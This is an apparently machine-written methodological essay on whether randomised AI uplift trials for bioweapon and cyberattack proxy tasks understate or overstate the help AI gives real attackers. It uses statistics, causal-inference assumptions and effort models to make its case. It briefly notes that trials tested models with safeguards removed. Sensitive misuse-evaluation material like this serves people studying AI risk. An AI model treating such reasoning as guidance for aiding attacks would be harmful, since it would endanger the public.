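# Do AI uplift trials with cooperative participants give a lower bound on how much AI helps real attackers?

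## Uplift trials and the claim that they give a lower bound

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give AI to some volunteers but not to others, then compare how well the two groups do. The trials most relevant to public safety use tasks that resemble steps of a biological or cyber attack. Researchers run them because they worry that large language models, which answer questions and write code in products such as ChatGPT, might help someone carry out an attack they lack the skill to carry out alone.

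Readers of uplift trials often treat the result as a lower bound on how much AI helps real attackers. They reason that attackers have more time than volunteers and care more about succeeding, so AI must help them at least as much. If this inference is sound, a trial that finds a large gain shows that attackers gain a lot too, but otherwise the trial may have measured help that attackers do not need.

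Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to a person's performance on a task. Other sources use the word differently. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Gipiškis and colleagues (2026) found that RAND, an American research organisation, applies it to any increase in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. Gipiškis and colleagues also point out that the word implies improvement, although access to AI can have no effect or make performance worse.

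### What the comparison measures

The definition compares a person with AI to the same person without it, but nobody can observe both, because someone who has worked on a problem with a chatbot cannot then approach it fresh. A randomised trial therefore assigns AI to participants at random. People differ in skill, patience and prior knowledge, but random assignment spreads those differences across the groups, so a gap in results larger than luck would produce is the effect of AI. The group with AI is called the AI arm, and the comparison group, which usually has the internet, is called the control arm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains this choice by saying that the usefulness of AI has to be measured against the most easily accessible alternative.

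What the comparison identifies is an average:

average uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 30 succeed with AI while 20 succeed without it. The risk difference (30% minus 20%) is 10 percentage points, and the risk ratio (30% divided by 20%) is 1.5. Neither figure shows whose results changed. AI may have helped 10 people succeed who would otherwise have failed and made no difference to the other 90, or it may have helped 25 and misled 15 who would otherwise have succeeded. The average effect also describes only the people in the trial, and applying it to anyone else requires a further argument.

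Gipiškis and colleagues propose 33 guidelines based on five principles, which are transparency and four kinds of validity from the social sciences. One of the four, external validity, concerns the people, tasks and settings to which a finding extends. They recommend that researchers report each finding in a fixed form that states the population, the task, the size of the change caused by assignment to AI, the alternative it was compared with and the period, and adds that any wider claim needs more evidence. In their view, a claim that doesn't fit this form usually overreaches. For new claims about the effect of AI, they also want a p-value below 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05, so that a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise in fewer than one in 200 trials if AI had no effect. The guidelines are a proposal and have not yet been pilot tested. Judged against the fixed form,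 the lower-bound reading keeps the size of the change but replaces the cooperative participants with real attackers.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to an AI arm (77 people) or an internet-only arm (76 people), where AI tools were blocked on the devices and the network. Participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, with five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. After a compulsory first task in pipetting, they chose which others to attempt, but only those who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each came from, though participants knew whether they had AI. In the cyber domain, Aguirre,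 van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave AI tools to half of their 157 participants and set everyone challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation and the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon or break into a hospital, so such exercises use proxy tasks, which are safe but call on similar abilities. Success at the proxy may not predict success at the real task, and this problem is separate from whether the volunteers resemble attackers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest first checking a proxy against similar safe tasks, and trusting it only if it predicts more than a quarter of the variation in people's results on those tasks.

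Some studies of misuse do not meet this standard of comparison. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists randomised trials alongside a classroom exercise that had no controlled estimate of uplift. A study without a control arm gives no uplift figure that could serve as a lower bound.

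### Who stands in for the attacker

Uplift trials cannot recruit the attackers whose uplift matters most, because attackers are few and hide what they do, and no responsible laboratory would give them a capable model and bench space. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed people with experience of running uplift trials, and report in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that researchers therefore recruit students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ systematically from an adversary's. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, says a truly representative sample is probably impossible to obtain, and suggests setting pay to imitate a malicious actor's motivation.

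The participants standing in for attackers have varied a good deal. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and fifty people at student level. At about the same time, RAND had fifteen groups of three play the "bad guys" and plan a biological attack, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

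Uplift trials are cooperative trials, meaning that the participants sign up, accept pay, follow the rules and go home at a set time. The volunteers in the trial by Hong and colleagues earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. Unlike an attacker, they were not allowed to use email or messaging, post questions on online forums (though they could read them), or study the subject at home.

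Some of the differences between volunteers and attackers also make the data trustworthy. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, most participants who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for a good score. The researchers mention this as a strength because these participants had little reason to cheat by using AI in the control arm. But they also had little reason to keep working when a question became tedious.

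### The argument for a lower bound

The lower-bound reading is the inference that real attackers gain at least as much from AI as trial participants did. It has the following steps.

1. Trial participants have less time than a real attacker, less motivation, and less practice in using AI.
2. Each of these shortfalls lowers the uplift that the trial measures.
3. So the true uplift of a real attacker is at least as large as the measured figure.

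The first premise is plausible for most trials, but more so for some than for others. OpenAI limited participants to five-hour sessions for security reasons and acknowledged that malicious actors are unlikely to face such a limit. It also reported that only two of the 100 participants failed to finish in time and that the median participant needed about three hours, so the limit affected very few of them. Participants with no stake in the answer may have stopped once it looked good enough, in which case they lacked motivation rather than time. Nobody can tell from completion times whether this happened.

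The argument for a lower bound is more convincing when it rests on practice with AI. Hong and colleagues' volunteers had four hours of training in using language models, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that their participants generally used poor strategies for getting help from the models. An attacker with months to practise could learn better ones. The argument is weaker for skill in the subject itself, since a biologist with a doctorate may be less motivated than an attacker but far more competent than most attackers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) advise that a sample should match the users of concern, and note that some stand-ins are more skilled than many threat actors.

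The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Of the three shortfalls, that premise holds for lack of practice with AI but may not hold for lack of time or motivation. More practice with AI would improve results in the AI arm and barely change those in the control arm, because knowing how to question a chatbot is of little use to someone who has none, so the gap would widen. More time and motivation would raise results in both arms, since control participants who give up early also do worse than a determined person would. The gap could then widen, stay the same or shrink. A trial's results can therefore be too low as an estimate of what attackers can achieve without understating how much AI adds.

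The lower-bound claim also depends on an unstated premise, that no other feature of the trial raises measured uplift. At least two features could raise it: the restrictions on the control arm and the choice of model. Vaccaro and colleagues warn researchers against comparison conditions that artificially depress what people achieve unaided, and a ban on asking questions in forums or writing to a knowledgeable friend might have that effect. The ban applies to both arms, but people in the AI arm can still ask the model. As for the choice of model, Anthropic's participants used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, OpenAI gave its experts a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, and Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off. This is a sensible way to find out how much a model could help in the worst case, but an attacker who has only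 the public product and cannot get past its safeguards will receive less help than the volunteers did.

### A principle from the testing of models

The lower-bound reading probably comes from a sound principle about testing AI systems on their own. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a system completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much. If it fails, they learn much less, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or further training. Using such methods to get a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and testers never know whether they have finished it.

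Their example comes from a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of one class of flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The first score was correct as a minimum, but as a measure of the model's ability it was far too low and falsely reassuring.

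Test results for current models are still described as lower bounds. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 safety documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, notes that outside testers had very little time with the model and that their results are therefore a lower bound. The inference is reasonable for those tests, which measured the model's own performance in machine-learning research, because testers with more time would be very unlikely to find less capability.

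Uplift is the difference between participants' performance with AI and without it, and human effort affects both. The principle that a capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do is about a single quantity, so it doesn't cover the performance without AI that gets subtracted. People may apply it to uplift trials because these share the outward features of capability evaluations: too little time, imperfect elicitation, and a score that more effort might raise.

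Barnett and Thiergart are more cautious, warning that a capability shown in one context may not carry over to another, and that testing for misuse works only if the testers are better than attackers at drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. They think testers can achieve this against amateurs but doubt that they can against states. A failed attempt by hourly staff does not meet the requirement that testers be better than attackers.

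### What researchers have claimed in print

Published remarks about underestimation tend to be narrower than the claim that trials give a lower bound. Hong and colleagues write that their study "may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve". This is a tentative remark about what novices who are better with AI could achieve, and they do not say that attackers would gain more from AI than the volunteers did. They also advise against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, which is a reason not to treat the figure as a maximum but does not establish that it is a minimum. OpenAI's remark about time limits is similarly modest, and leads only to the suggestion that future studies might allow more time.

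Zhang and colleagues say that benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions in one go with no person involved, might "systematically underestimate or overestimate" the true effect of language models on what people can do. They are giving a reason to run uplift trials, not saying which way the trials themselves err.

The strong claim, then, is mostly implied. A paper lists its limitations, several of which suggest that participants could have done better, and the reader concludes that the uplift figure must be a lower bound.

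### The opposite reading

Sceptics also assume a determined attacker, but they conclude that trials exaggerate how much AI helps. They focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) review the early studies in these terms in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They cite a United States commission on biotechnology, which held in January 2024 that language models offered no new information beyond what was already on the internet. The commission was judging models that are now well out of date, but the sceptics' reasoning does not depend on them. If the information is online, determined attackers will find it anyway, and a chatbot only saves them some searching time. A volunteer who would have given up after an hour gets the answer only because of the chatbot. Part of what trials count as uplift is therefore effort that an attacker would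 have supplied anyway. Peppin and colleagues do not themselves draw this conclusion about trials, but it follows naturally from the idea of marginal risk.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and groups with comparable resources may receive less relative uplift because their abilities are already high without AI. It adds that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when it reaches people with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. It recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user and not extrapolating from any one of them. Barnett and Thiergart make the related point that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to coax help out of a model that is no more capable than they are.

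A different doubt is whether the tests use the right tasks. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons*, says that existing tests arguably miss the physical bottlenecks that make sceptics doubt AI-enabled bioweapons, and that answering those sceptics probably requires trials with physical work. This criticism is compatible with the view that attackers gain more from AI than volunteers do on any given task.

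The disagreement about people is therefore about whether more determined attackers gain more or less from AI. If AI makes each hour of effort more productive, those who try hardest gain most, and trials with volunteers understate the danger. But those attackers gain least if AI mainly does work that a persistent attacker would have done without it. Both patterns could hold, for different tasks and attackers. The question is when the uplift measured in a cooperative trial is a minimum for a real attacker's uplift, and when it is too high.

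## The logic of the bound: which quantity, which people, which scale

Two quantities help decide whether a trial result is a minimum for attackers: p0, the share of a group that succeeds at a task without AI, and p1, the share that succeeds with it. The control arm estimates p0 for trial participants, and the AI arm estimates p1. Attackers have their own p0 and p1, which nobody has measured. Someone who expects attackers to do "at least as well" as volunteers may mean either of two claims.

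The success claim is that attackers with AI succeed at least as often as the AI arm did:

p1(attackers) ≥ p1(participants)

The uplift claim is that attackers gain at least as much from AI as participants did:

p1(attackers) − p0(attackers) ≥ p1(participants) − p0(participants)

Suppose 10% of the control arm and 30% of the AI arm succeed, while attackers would succeed 70% of the time without AI and 75% with it. The trial's 30% success rate is then a lower bound on the attackers' success rate with AI, but its 20-point uplift is not a lower bound on their uplift, which is 5 points. The example doesn't rely on unusual attackers, since one would expect determined people to do better than the volunteers both with and without AI.

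Rearranged, the uplift claim is that attackers lead participants by at least as much when both groups have AI as when neither does. In the example, their lead shrinks from 60 points to 45, so the claim fails.

The lower-bound reading is a claim about uplift, but most of the reasons people give for it (more time, more motivation) support a claim about how often attackers with AI succeed. A hospital preparing for attackers who already have AI needs to know that success rate. A company deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know the uplift, because a restriction can remove only the uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful uplift as the advantage that a determined user gets from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Their definition compares a determined user with AI to a determined user without it, whereas the control arm of a cooperative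 trial shows what a volunteer does without AI.

### What each claim assumes

Economists have studied inferences of this kind for decades, mostly in work on schooling and wages. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, asked what researchers can learn about a treatment if they assume little more than that a larger dose never lowers anyone's outcome. For schooling, this means an extra year never lowers a person's wage. The assumption concerns the same person's outcomes at different doses.

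Monotone treatment selection is an assumption about different people. It holds that those who in fact stay at school longer would earn at least as much, on average, as early leavers if both groups had the same schooling. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, compare the two assumptions and warn against confusing them.

If effort is the treatment, monotone selection and monotone response together imply the success claim, that attackers with AI succeed at least as often as the AI arm. By monotone selection, attackers with AI who tried only as hard as the volunteers did would succeed at least as often as the volunteers with AI. By monotone response, trying as hard as they really would doesn't lower the attackers' success.

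The same argument applies without AI, so attackers' p0 is also at least as high as participants' p0. Because both inequalities point the same way, attackers' gain from AI could be larger or smaller than participants' gain. The uplift claim therefore needs a further assumption, that the gain does not fall as motivation rises. This assumption concerns the shape of the relation between effort and success, while the two monotonicity assumptions restrict only its direction.

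Assumptions about the shape of a response curve can greatly change estimates of a gain. Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, assumed that each extra year of schooling adds less than the year before. Adding this assumption to monotone response and monotone selection substantially lowered the largest returns to schooling compatible with their American survey data. For uplift, the question is how much AI adds to effort that is already high, which the next section covers with an effort model.

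Even the success claim can fail. Manski and Pepper give conditions under which a group that looks more committed does at least as well on average, and illustrate them with farming. A crop depends on seed, planting effort, and weather. A researcher cannot see effort but can count hours of labour. With the same seed, farms with more hours will on average produce at least as much if effort raises output, longer hours tend to go with more effort, and the weather is unrelated to either. In an uplift trial, access to AI corresponds to seed, and motivation to hours. The weather corresponds to everything else that affects success, including skill, equipment, and the risks of detection and arrest that trials leave out.

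Some of this is probably related to motivation. The most determined attackers may be less skilled than expert volunteers, so the claim that real attackers would succeed at least as often as trial participants is more plausible when the participants are novices than when they are experts.

Researchers could test the assumption behind the uplift claim, at least over the range of motivation that money can produce. McCaslin and colleagues note that proper incentives may change participants' performance dramatically. That concerns p0 and p1 individually, and paying everyone more would not show how the gap between them depends on motivation. To measure that, a trial would have to randomise both pay and access to AI, creating four groups, and compare the gain from AI among better-paid participants with the gain among the rest.

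In Amazon's study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, some participants wrote an attack plan with a model from the start, while others wrote one without it and revised it with the model on a second day. The revision condition is closer to the case of an attacker who would have worked hard even without AI. However, no group revised its plans without the model, so the measured improvement combines the effect of AI with the effect of a second day's work.

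### The sign of an effect and its size

Political scientists who study how results carry over to new settings distinguish between predicting the size of an effect and predicting only its sign, meaning whether it is positive or negative. Predicting the sign requires weaker assumptions. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, built a formal framework for accumulating evidence that centers on agreement of signs.

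In the example of 20 points against 5, the sign of the effect carries over but its size does not. The lower-bound reading leaves the exact figure open, but "at least 20 points" is still a claim about size, so it needs an assumption about size.

A common way to support a claim about the sign of an effect is to run the experiment on deliberately varied groups, chosen so that the effect in the target population probably lies between theirs. A trial with one kind of volunteer doesn't provide that range. Reweighting the results to give the most committed participants more weight helps only if some participants are as committed as attackers. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, formally state the requirement that every kind of person in the target population must have had some chance of being in the trial. The same limit applies to tasks. Chou, Schultzberg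 and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, point out that reweighting can correct for a different mix of tasks but can't recover the effect on tasks that an experiment never included, however much data it collected.

### Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

The lower-bound claim can fail because of simple arithmetic. Attackers who succeed 70% of the time without AI can gain at most 30 percentage points from it. If a trial finds a gain of 40 points, that cannot be a minimum for any group that succeeds more than 60% of the time without AI, whatever its motivation.

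The gain starts to shrink well before the ceiling. Colnet and colleagues explain why with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, in which one group plays once, the other doesn't play, and researchers count the deaths a month later. The game kills one player in six, but it adds deaths only among people who would otherwise have survived the month. In a healthy population, the difference in death rates between the groups is close to one in six. The same game makes almost no difference in a population where nearly everyone would die of something else within the month.

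AI might prevent the same share of failures among attackers as among volunteers. If AI raises volunteers' success rate from 10% to 30%, it prevents 20 of every 90 failures, or 22%. Preventing 22% of failures would add just under 7 points for attackers who succeed 70% of the time without AI, and about 1 point for those who succeed 95% of the time. These attackers would gain less because fewer of them would have failed without AI, even though they are no worse at using it.

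Floor effects produce a different error. When a task is so hard that almost no volunteer completes it in either arm, the measured gain is close to zero. But a skilled attacker might be just short of success and need only what the model supplies. The measured gain is then a true lower bound on the attacker's gain, but it is useless as a guide to the danger.

The scale matters too, because one group can gain more than another in percentage points but less as a ratio. Colnet and colleagues give the example of a treatment for high blood pressure that cut the risk of stroke by the same 40% in two groups of patients. In the moderate-risk group, where 20% would otherwise have had a stroke, the risk fell by 8 points. In the mild-risk group, where 1.5% would have had one, it fell by 0.6 points, about a thirteenth as much.

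The table compares the trial with two invented groups of attackers, the second of them the group from the earlier example.

| Scale | Participants, 10% to 30% | Attackers, 20% to 45% | Attackers, 70% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Gain as a ratio | 3.0 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| Fall in the failure rate | 22% | 31% | 17% |

For attackers who start at 20%, the trial's gain in percentage points is a valid lower bound, but its ratio is not. When attackers have a higher success rate without AI than participants do, a lower bound on the ratio is the stronger claim. If AI multiplies the attackers' success rate by at least as much as the participants', it must also add at least as many percentage points, but it can add that many points without multiplying the rate by as much. A reader who applies "three times as likely to succeed" from a trial of novices to capable attackers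 is therefore making the stronger claim, usually without noticing.

Colnet and colleagues argue that a difference in points is generally the easiest measure to apply to a new population, because researchers need to adjust only for characteristics that change the effect, not for those that only predict the outcome. Their roulette example is an exception. When success rates are near a ceiling, the gain in points depends on the unaided success rate, so anyone applying a trial result to attackers has to know or assume how often attackers succeed without AI.

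Some studies do not measure success rates. Amazon's study had experts grade written plans for accuracy and completeness on eleven-point scales and estimate each plan's probability of success. A one-point rise in a plan's grade does not correspond to a fixed number of additional successful attacks, and the step from 3 to 4 may matter much less than the step from 8 to 9. A lower bound on how much AI raises grades therefore does not give a lower bound on how much it raises attackers' success rates.

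### People whom AI makes worse

An average gain can hide people whom AI misled. If 10% of participants succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, as many as 10 in every hundred may be people who would succeed without AI but fail with it. Colnet and colleagues note that when a treatment helps some people and harms others, researchers cannot work out the two shares separately from the data.

Trials with volunteers can understate how often AI makes attackers fail, because AI can only do this to people who would otherwise have succeeded, and few volunteers would have. Suppose AI helps a quarter of the people who would have failed to succeed, and misleads a quarter of those who would have succeeded into failing. Out of 100 volunteers, of whom 10 would have succeeded alone, it helps 22.5 on average and misleads 2.5, for a gain of 20 points. Out of 100 attackers, of whom 70 would have succeeded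 alone, it helps 7.5 and misleads 17.5, for a loss of 10 points. The attackers do worse with AI even though the model is equally reliable for both groups, and they still succeed twice as often as volunteers with AI (60% versus 30%).

The equal rates probably underestimate skilled attackers, who are more likely to notice a wrong answer. They can also stop using a model that keeps giving them wrong answers, and anyone who can tell when AI is making things worse should not lose much by having access to it. The risk of being misled is greatest where mistakes take a long time to become apparent.

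### Attackers choose themselves

Researchers assign AI to volunteers at random, but attackers choose whether to attack, how to attack, and whether to use AI. Those choices can make their uplift higher or lower than the uplift measured in the trial.

If attackers take up AI because they expect it to help them, the ones who use it will tend to be the ones who gain most. *order bounds*, a teaching page on the economics of schooling, uses the term monotone treatment matching for this type of assumption, that people end up with the treatment that suits them. Applied here, it implies that attackers would do better than volunteers when both have AI and worse when neither does. Attackers would then gain more from AI than volunteers do, so the uplift measured in volunteers would be a lower bound. *order bounds* gives the assumption as an illustration, without claiming that it is true. The assumption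 is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for the lower bound, which is that attackers are more determined than volunteers, because more determined people should not do worse without AI.

Selection by existing skill has the opposite effect. If most people who attempt attacks could already carry them out, they will often succeed without AI, so it has less to add. Skill also distorts comparisons if abler attackers adopt AI first, because the gap between adopters and the rest will then exaggerate uplift. Manski and Pepper show a similar problem in the study of wages. They assume that people who stay at school longer would have earned more anyway, which is called monotone selection, so the gap in wages includs that advantage. Even if everyone gains the same amount from each year of schooling, this assumption gives an upper limit on the gain but no lower limit.

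AI may also bring in people who would not otherwise have tried. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An uplift trial helps estimate only the probability of success. Suppose ten existing groups make one attempt each and their success rate rises from 70% to 75%, which adds half a successful attack on average. If AI also persuades twenty novices to make one attempt each, and they succeed 30% of the time, that adds six more. Total harm can therefore rise steeply even if the uplift to the original attackers is far below the trial figure. A trial that tells all its participants to attempt the task cannot measure this increase in the number of attackers.

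### One step and a whole attack

Most trials measure only one or a few steps of an attack, but an attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose AI raises success at one step from 10% to 30%, and the remaining steps together succeed 10% of the time with or without AI. The chance that the whole attack succeeds then rises from 1% to 3%. Success triples in both cases, but the gain is 20 percentage points for the step and only 2 for the attack. The percentage-point gain on a single step therefore does not give a lower bound on the gain for a whole attack, even for the trial's participants.

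The result changes if AI helps with every step. If an attack has five independent steps that each succeed half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 60%, the attack succeeds nearly 8% of the time. The gain of about 5 percentage points is again smaller than the 10-point gain on each step, but the attack's success rate has multiplied by about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for each step. A reader who knew only the ratio for one step would underestimate the effect on the whole attack.

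Multiplying the steps' success probabilities is a simplification. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which models cyberattacks this way, treats each step as a success or a failure and acknowledges that this leaves out partial successes and their effects on later steps. It also notes that when attackers already succeed at a step every time, AI cannot raise that step's probability, though it may improve the quality of the work and make a later step more likely to succeed. A trial that measured only success at the earlier step would find no uplift.

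Amazon's researchers dealt with this by asking experts to judge both the separate elements of each plan and the likelihood that the whole plan would work, which keeps the two quantities separate. But the estimates for the whole plan are still opinions about a document, and an expert who overrates fluent writing will overrate the plans that AI helped to write.

### Sampling error and null results

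A real trial only estimates the success rates that this example has treated as exact. If the 10% and 30% came from two arms of 30 people each, the estimated gain would be 20 points, with a conventional 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 40. With 100 people in each arm, the interval would run from about 9 to 31. An unbiased estimate is too high about as often as it is too low, so it would be unsafe to claim "at least 20 points" even for another sample from the same pool of volunteers. The lower end of the interval is a more defensible minimum for the volunteers, but extending it to attackers still requires the assumption about gains.

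Small trials can also mislead if people hear mainly about the striking results, because those results tend to overestimate the gain. With 30 people in each arm and 10% success in the control arm, a gain must be roughly 30 percentage points to meet the 0.005 significance threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. If the true gain is 20 points, every trial of this size that meets the threshold will have overestimated it. The guidelines therefore put more weight on effect sizes and their intervals than on whether a result meets a threshold.

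Taking the best result from several is risky for a related reason. A researcher might measure uplift on six tasks and report the largest gain as the minimum AI can provide. Manski and Pepper show that when analysts build a lower bound by taking the highest of several noisy estimates, the bound is too high on average, and that the error is larger with smaller samples and more groups.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours or see AI-generated answers in an ordinary search engine. This help usually raises success in the control arm, which makes the measured gain too small. That is a good reason to think a trial understates uplift for its own participants, but it is unrelated to how attackers differ from them.

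A null result gives almost no information when read as a minimum. If 10% of participants succeed in each of two arms of 30, the confidence interval runs from about 15 points worse with AI to 15 points better. Read as a minimum, this shows only that AI does not lower attackers' success rate by more than about 15 points. RAND's early comparison of fifteen planning groups, which found no statistically significant difference in the viability of their plans, is therefore of little use as a minimum. People who find such results reassuring are treating them as a maximum, which requires the opposite assumption, that attackers gain no more than volunteers. Treating positive results as minimums and null results as reassurance means switching between incompatible assumptions depending on the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports of small trials state what the experiment has the statistical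 power to show and what it does not.

### Where the reading is strongest

The lower-bound reading is strongest when attackers, like volunteers, almost never succeed without AI. Suppose no volunteer completes a task unaided and 30% complete it with AI. If attackers would complete it at most 5% of the time unaided, and at least as often as the volunteers with AI (the success claim), their uplift is at least 25 percentage points. This argument does not assume that gains never fall with motivation. In general, if the success claim holds, the trial figure can exceed the attackers' true gain by no more than the attackers' lead over volunteers when neither group has AI, so when that lead is tiny, the trial figure is nearly a lower bound on the attackers' uplift.

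The argument therefore depends on evidence about unaided attackers. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. But the bound applies to the number of attempts multiplied by their success rate, and attacks may be rare because few people try. Even repeated failures would leave the success rate uncertain. If ten independent groups had tried and all had failed, a true success rate as high as 26% would still be compatible with that record at the usual 95% confidence level.

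Trials measure individual steps of a biological attack, so the near-zero rate of unaided success also has to hold for the step in the trial. Small groups may well have almost no chance of completing a whole attack unaided, but a determined group might manage many of the steps by taking a course or hiring someone. The best candidate for a true lower bound is therefore a step that volunteers often complete with AI and that attackers can hardly ever complete without it, however long they try and whatever other help they find.

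## When AI replaces effort that attackers would supply anyway

How often attackers would complete a step without AI depends largely on how much work they put into it. AI can do part of that work for them (effort substitution), for instance by finding in a minute a paper that would have taken a day to track down. It can also make all of their own work more productive (complementarity), as a good tutor does, so that people who try harder gain more. We can't tell these effects apart from a trial in which everyone works for about the same time, but they imply very different gains for someone who works ten times as long.

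### A model of success and effort

Suppose the chance of completing a task depends only on effective hours, the hours the same work would take without AI. AI could add a fixed number of effective hours to a person's own (substitution) or multiply the person's own hours (complementarity). Suppose also that trial participants work 100 hours and attackers work 1,000, about six months full-time. These figures are illustrative, though 100 hours is not far from the 156 hours of laboratory sessions in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

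Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) built a fuller model of this kind in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. One curve gives a novice's chance of success for each amount of time invested, and another gives the share of attackers who would invest each amount. The expected annual harm is the chance of success averaged across these attackers, multiplied by the number of attempts a year and the damage per success. They assume that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. In this model, a trial measures the chance of success only at the number of hours its participants work, while the harm depends on the chance of success at the hours attackers work.

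Take an easy task, where the chance of success after h effective hours is

p = 1 − exp(−h/200)

and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. On such a task, every hour brings the same small chance of success to anyone who has not yet succeeded, and the average wait is 200 hours. If AI adds 100 hours, the results are:

- Participants: 1 − exp(−100/200) = 39.3% without AI, and 1 − exp(−200/200) = 63.2% with it.
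- Attackers: 1 − exp(−1000/200) = 99.3% without AI, and 1 − exp(−1100/200) = 99.6% with it.

The gain in the trial is 23.9 percentage points, roughly 90 times the attackers' gain of 0.27 points. Nearly all the attackers would have succeeded anyway, so the extra hours barely raise their success rate.

A hard task might follow a curve of the same shape that rises 25 times as slowly:

p = 1 − exp(−h/5000)

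Suppose that AI now doubles each person's hours.

- Participants: 1 − exp(−100/5000) = 2.0% without AI, and 1 − exp(−200/5000) = 3.9% with it.
- Attackers: 1 − exp(−1000/5000) = 18.1% without AI, and 1 − exp(−2000/5000) = 33.0% with it.

Attackers gain 14.8 points and participants gain 1.9, so the trial greatly understates the attackers' gain in points. As a ratio, the gain is 1.98 for participants and 1.82 for attackers, so the trial slightly overstates it.

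Other tasks yield almost nothing until a person has mastered nearly all of what they require, after which success comes quickly. This curve has a threshold at 1,000 hours, where half of those who try succeed:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(h − 1000)/150))

Let AI add 100 hours, exactly as on the easy task.

- Participants: 0.25% without AI (100 hours), and 0.48% with it (200 hours).
- Attackers: 50.0% without AI (1,000 hours), and 66.1% with it (1,100 hours).

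Participants gain 0.2 points and attackers gain 16. Even though AI only replaces effort here, the trial figure is a valid lower bound, but a very low one. The 100 hours help someone who is close to succeeding much more than someone who still has 900 hours to go.

The table works out all three tasks under both assumptions about AI.

| Task | Participants' gain, either way | Attackers' gain if AI adds 100 hours | Attackers' gain if AI doubles their hours |
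|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 23.9 points | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Hard | 1.9 points | 1.6 points | 14.8 points |
| Threshold | 0.2 points | 16.1 points | 49.9 points |

The table has a single column for participants because adding 100 hours to their effort and doubling it both give 200 hours. In either case, the result of a trial of the hard task would be a rise from 2.0% to 3.9%, which wouldn't show whether attackers gain 1.6 points (if AI adds 100 hours) or 14.8 points (if it doubles their hours).

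Substitution alone, then, does not make the trial figure badly wrong. When each extra hour adds less than the one before, as on the easy and hard tasks, a fixed number of added hours always helps people less if they already work more. But on the hard task the difference is small (attackers gain 1.6 points and participants 1.9), because attackers are still far from certain success. The lower-bound reading fails badly when attackers would almost always succeed without AI. It fails there even if AI complements their effort, since doubling the hours of people who already succeed 99.3% of the time adds only 0.7 points. Even on the threshold task, it fails for attackers who would work more than 1,800 hours, because they gain less from 100 extra hours than the participants do.

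For the easy and hard tasks, doubling someone's hours is equivalent to giving that person a second independent attempt, so the gain is p0 × (1 − p0), where p0 is the success rate without AI. The gain is largest when p0 is 50% and falls symmetrically on either side. If participants succeed 2% of the time without AI, attackers who work longer gain at least as many percentage points as participants do, unless the attackers' own success rate without AI is above 98%. If participants succeed 39.3% of the time, their gain is no longer a lower bound once the attackers' rate exceeds 60.7%.

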